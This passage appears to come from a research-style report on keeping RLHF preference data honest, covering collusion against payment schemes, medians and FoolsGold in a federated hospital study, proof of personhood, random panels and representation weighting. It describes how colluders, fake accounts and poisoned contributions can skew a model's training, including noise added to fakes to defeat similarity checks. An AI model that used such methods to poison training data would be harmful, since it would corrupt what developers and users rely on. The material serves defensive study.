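| Dissenters' reports | Result | Distance from the dissenter's true opinion | Charge | Total cost to each dissenter |
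|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenter, truthful | 24% | 0.1296 | 0.0144 | 0.1440 |
| One dissenter, claims 100% | 28% | 0.1024 | 0.0576 | 0.1600 |
| Two dissenters, truthful | 28% | 0.1024 | 0.0114 | 0.1138 |
| Two dissenters, both claim 100% | 36% | 0.0576 | 0.0455 | 0.1031 |

A lone dissenter who exaggerates loses more than they gain, but two dissenters who exaggerate together both end up better off. Each person's charge depends on how much their report harms the others, judging by what the others report, so each colluder's false report makes the other's look less harmful. One person with two accounts could do the same.

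The charge also has to matter to the person who pays it. A company that wants a model to recommend its products might pay a charge that would deter an ordinary judge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that an AI company could use negative payments. A developer could make the charges more acceptable by deducting them from a fixed fee paid to everyone. Park and colleagues tested reward models for summarising text, but they did not test whether the payments make people honest.

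*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes bonuses and penalties that depend on how a judge's comparison fits with other people's. Each judge needs to compare only one pair. The method assumes that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, at least as large a majority prefers A to C. Judges then earn more when they are all honest than in any other stable arrangement where they all behave alike. This doesn't rule out manipulation by a small group with its own plan, or by a judge who cares more about the model than about the money. A second version is for people in a network whose opinions are correlated, so information about who knows whom could help set the payments.

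Paying judges for good work is hard in any case. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that people can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is usually no correct label to check a judge's label against. The finished model's quality is a poor measure of any one judge's effort, because it is known only late and reflects everyone's work.

### Medians and similarity checks

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a calculation that a minority of extreme contributions can't move far, such as a median or Solidago's regularised quantile. It doesn't try to change anyone's motives. The best test among these sources comes from federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model on their own patients' records and send only the resulting changes to a central computer. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and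 Alencar (2026) divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, trained a small model to predict which patients died, and then added fake hospitals.

The score is how often the model ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5, and the median scored about 0.89 without an attack. The similarity check, called FoolsGold, reduces the weight of participants whose contributions are too alike. The identity check admits only hospitals that a trusted authority has certified.

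| Attack on ten real hospitals | Median | Similarity check | Identity check, then average | Identity check, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 identical fakes | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 10 identical fakes | 0.500 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 10 fakes trained on reversed outcomes | 0.186 | 0.892 | 0.873 | not reported |
| 2 of the real hospitals reverse their outcomes | not reported | not reported | 0.411 | 0.893 |

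The median failed once half the participants were fake. The similarity check still worked at that point, but it failed when the attacker added different random noise to each fake's contributions. The real hospitals then resembled one another more than the fakes did, so the check reduced the real hospitals' weight. Five such fakes eventually held all the weight, and the score fell to 0.464. A similarity check on preference data could fail in the same way, because honest judges often agree.

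The identity check kept out every fake but did not stop certified hospitals from sending bad data. Combining it with the median handled both problems. Tertulino and colleagues tested only one or two such hospitals, so a larger group of dishonest insiders could still defeat the combination.

Trust weights could replace the identity check. With a restart probability of 0.2 and no fake seeds, fake accounts hold less than half the weight as long as less than a quarter of the trust given by genuine accounts goes to them. A weighted median could then limit their influence on the result. As in Solidago, this protection is weakest when honest judges are evenly split.

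Medians also discard knowledge that few judges have. The hospitals were all predicting the same outcome, so most of them could improve most parts of the model. But in preference data, perhaps three judges in a hundred know anything about a certain medicine. If the other 97 contribute nothing on that subject, the median is zero, so the three have no effect whether they are experts or saboteurs.

### Controlling who takes part

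Proof of personhood requires the owner of each account to show that they are a real person with no other account, for example with an identity document, an iris scan or attendance at one of many meetings held in different places at the same time. This stops one person from running a thousand accounts, as long as the organisation that does the checking is honest and careful. Tertulino and colleagues, writing about hospitals, say that getting a fake identity becomes as hard as deceiving or corrupting the issuer.

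Checking that each account belongs to a real person doesn't stop people from selling or lending their accounts, letting a language model answer for them, or colluding with each other. These checks are hardest on people who lack documents, live far from a meeting place or have good reason to stay anonymous. Hospitals are much easier to check, because there are few of them and public authorities already license them.

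*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a way to judge the quality of users without identifying them. A developer shows each user answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and treats a preference for the stronger model's answers as a sign of careful judgment. This could catch people who click at random. But an attacker could pass by choosing the stronger model's answers on every topic except the one they want to manipulate, and an honest user with unusual taste might fail.

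A developer could instead draw judges at random from a population register and give each an equal vote. Attackers then can't volunteer, and fake accounts aren't on the list. If 1% of the population were colluding, a panel of 1,000 would contain about ten colluders, and the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%.

That calculation assumes everyone accepts the invitation. If all the colluders accept but only a tenth of the others do, the colluders make up about 9% of the panel. Attackers who learn the members' names could also try to bribe them, so keeping the names secret and replacing the panel often would help.

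On an evenly split question, a panel of 1,000 with equal votes has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the trust network in which ten of 1,000 judges hold half the weight. The panel needn't take much of each member's time either. Each member would have to rank answers to only 33 prompts for the panel to cover the roughly 33,000 in InstructGPT's ranking data once.

The main drawback of a random panel is the loss of expertise. A panel is a good way to find out how gently the public wants a poem criticized, but few of its members could check a long computer program or a proof. A few judges chosen for their skill would probably do better on such questions, and trust networks are supposed to be good at finding such people.

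### Counting well-connected people less

Developers can also use information about who is connected to whom for the opposite of trust weighting, to keep well-connected people from having too much influence. *Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), notes that these people may be easier to reach and more active on the sites where developers collect feedback, so standard training may reflect their preferences more than the public's. Its method uses the relationships among judges to adjust how much each person's feedback counts. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, the method recovered the intended population's preferences more accurately and reduced differences in performance between language groups.

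The simplest correction of this kind divides each person's weight by their number of links. If Ana has 50 links, Ben has 5, and their weights start out equal, each of Ana's comparisons then counts a tenth as much as each of Ben's. PageRank does nearly the reverse. In a connected network where all links are mutual and equally strong, PageRank without restarts gives Ana ten times Ben's score. Dividing those scores by each person's number of links would give Ana and Ben equal weight.

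The two sides disagree about what the weights are for. Supporters of trust weighting want reliable judgments, so they treat many links from trusted people as evidence that someone judges well. Supporters of the correction think people with many such links are already over-represented, and want feedback that represents the public.

Well-connected people sometimes have typical preferences. *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) collected the preferences and friendships of more than 1,000 people through a Facebook app, found that those with the most friends represented the whole group very well, and recommended using such people instead of random polling. That result may depend on the topics and on who installed the app, so a developer should check whether well-connected judges prefer different answers from other judges before raising or lowering their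 weight.

Selecting judges for reliability can change the outcome. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human feedback and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. They argue that many inconsistent answers aren't real preferences, so removing them may be right. But a developer who believes the filter only removes noise could exclude a group's views without noticing.

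Representation can also guide whom a developer asks in the first place. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human answers to only some comparisons and uses an AI model to predict the rest. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. Their method estimates how much each human answer would improve the data, then multiplies this by

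$$w_i\,(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where w_i is the priority the developer gives person i, and U_i is how accurately the data already represent that person, on a scale up to 1. A lower ρ favors people whom the data represent badly. At ρ = −5, someone with a U of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.87.

Models trained with human answers to 20% of comparisons achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that correct answers to every comparison would have brought. At ρ = 1, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people sent them over a third of the questions and made the data less accurate for everyone on average. The priorities affected the finished models much less. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each measure of how well a model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points.

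These experiments used fictional people with ready-made answers and no reason to lie. In real use, an attacker could invent a profile that belongs to the priority group or that AI models predict badly, and would then be asked more often.

### Combining reliability and representation

The simplest combination uses trust only to decide who is accepted as a judge, then gives every accepted judge an equal vote. Advogato's flow method already works roughly like this. The developer could then draw random panels from the accepted judges and take medians of their answers. With equal votes, the developer loses any benefit from giving better judges more weight.

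A developer could recover some of that benefit by giving judges with a proven record more weight on factual questions, such as whether a program works or a quotation is accurate, and weighting all judges equally on tone and taste. Many answers involve both, so judges would have to rate accuracy and style separately.

Another option is to set each group's total weight by its share of the population and use trust only to divide that weight within the group. Speakers of a minority language would then keep their influence even if few speakers of the majority language vouched for them. But someone has to define the groups, and people may lie about which one they belong to.

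Small groups with little trust would also become attractive targets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but has only 1% of the trust, and an attacker who joins it obtains another 0.5%. Fixed group weights would give the attacker a third of the group's weight, or 3.3% of the total, instead of about 0.5%. The developer could reduce this by capping each group's weight at three times its share of the trust. The attacker would then have about 1.5%, but the group's real members would have only about 3%, although they make up 10% of the population.
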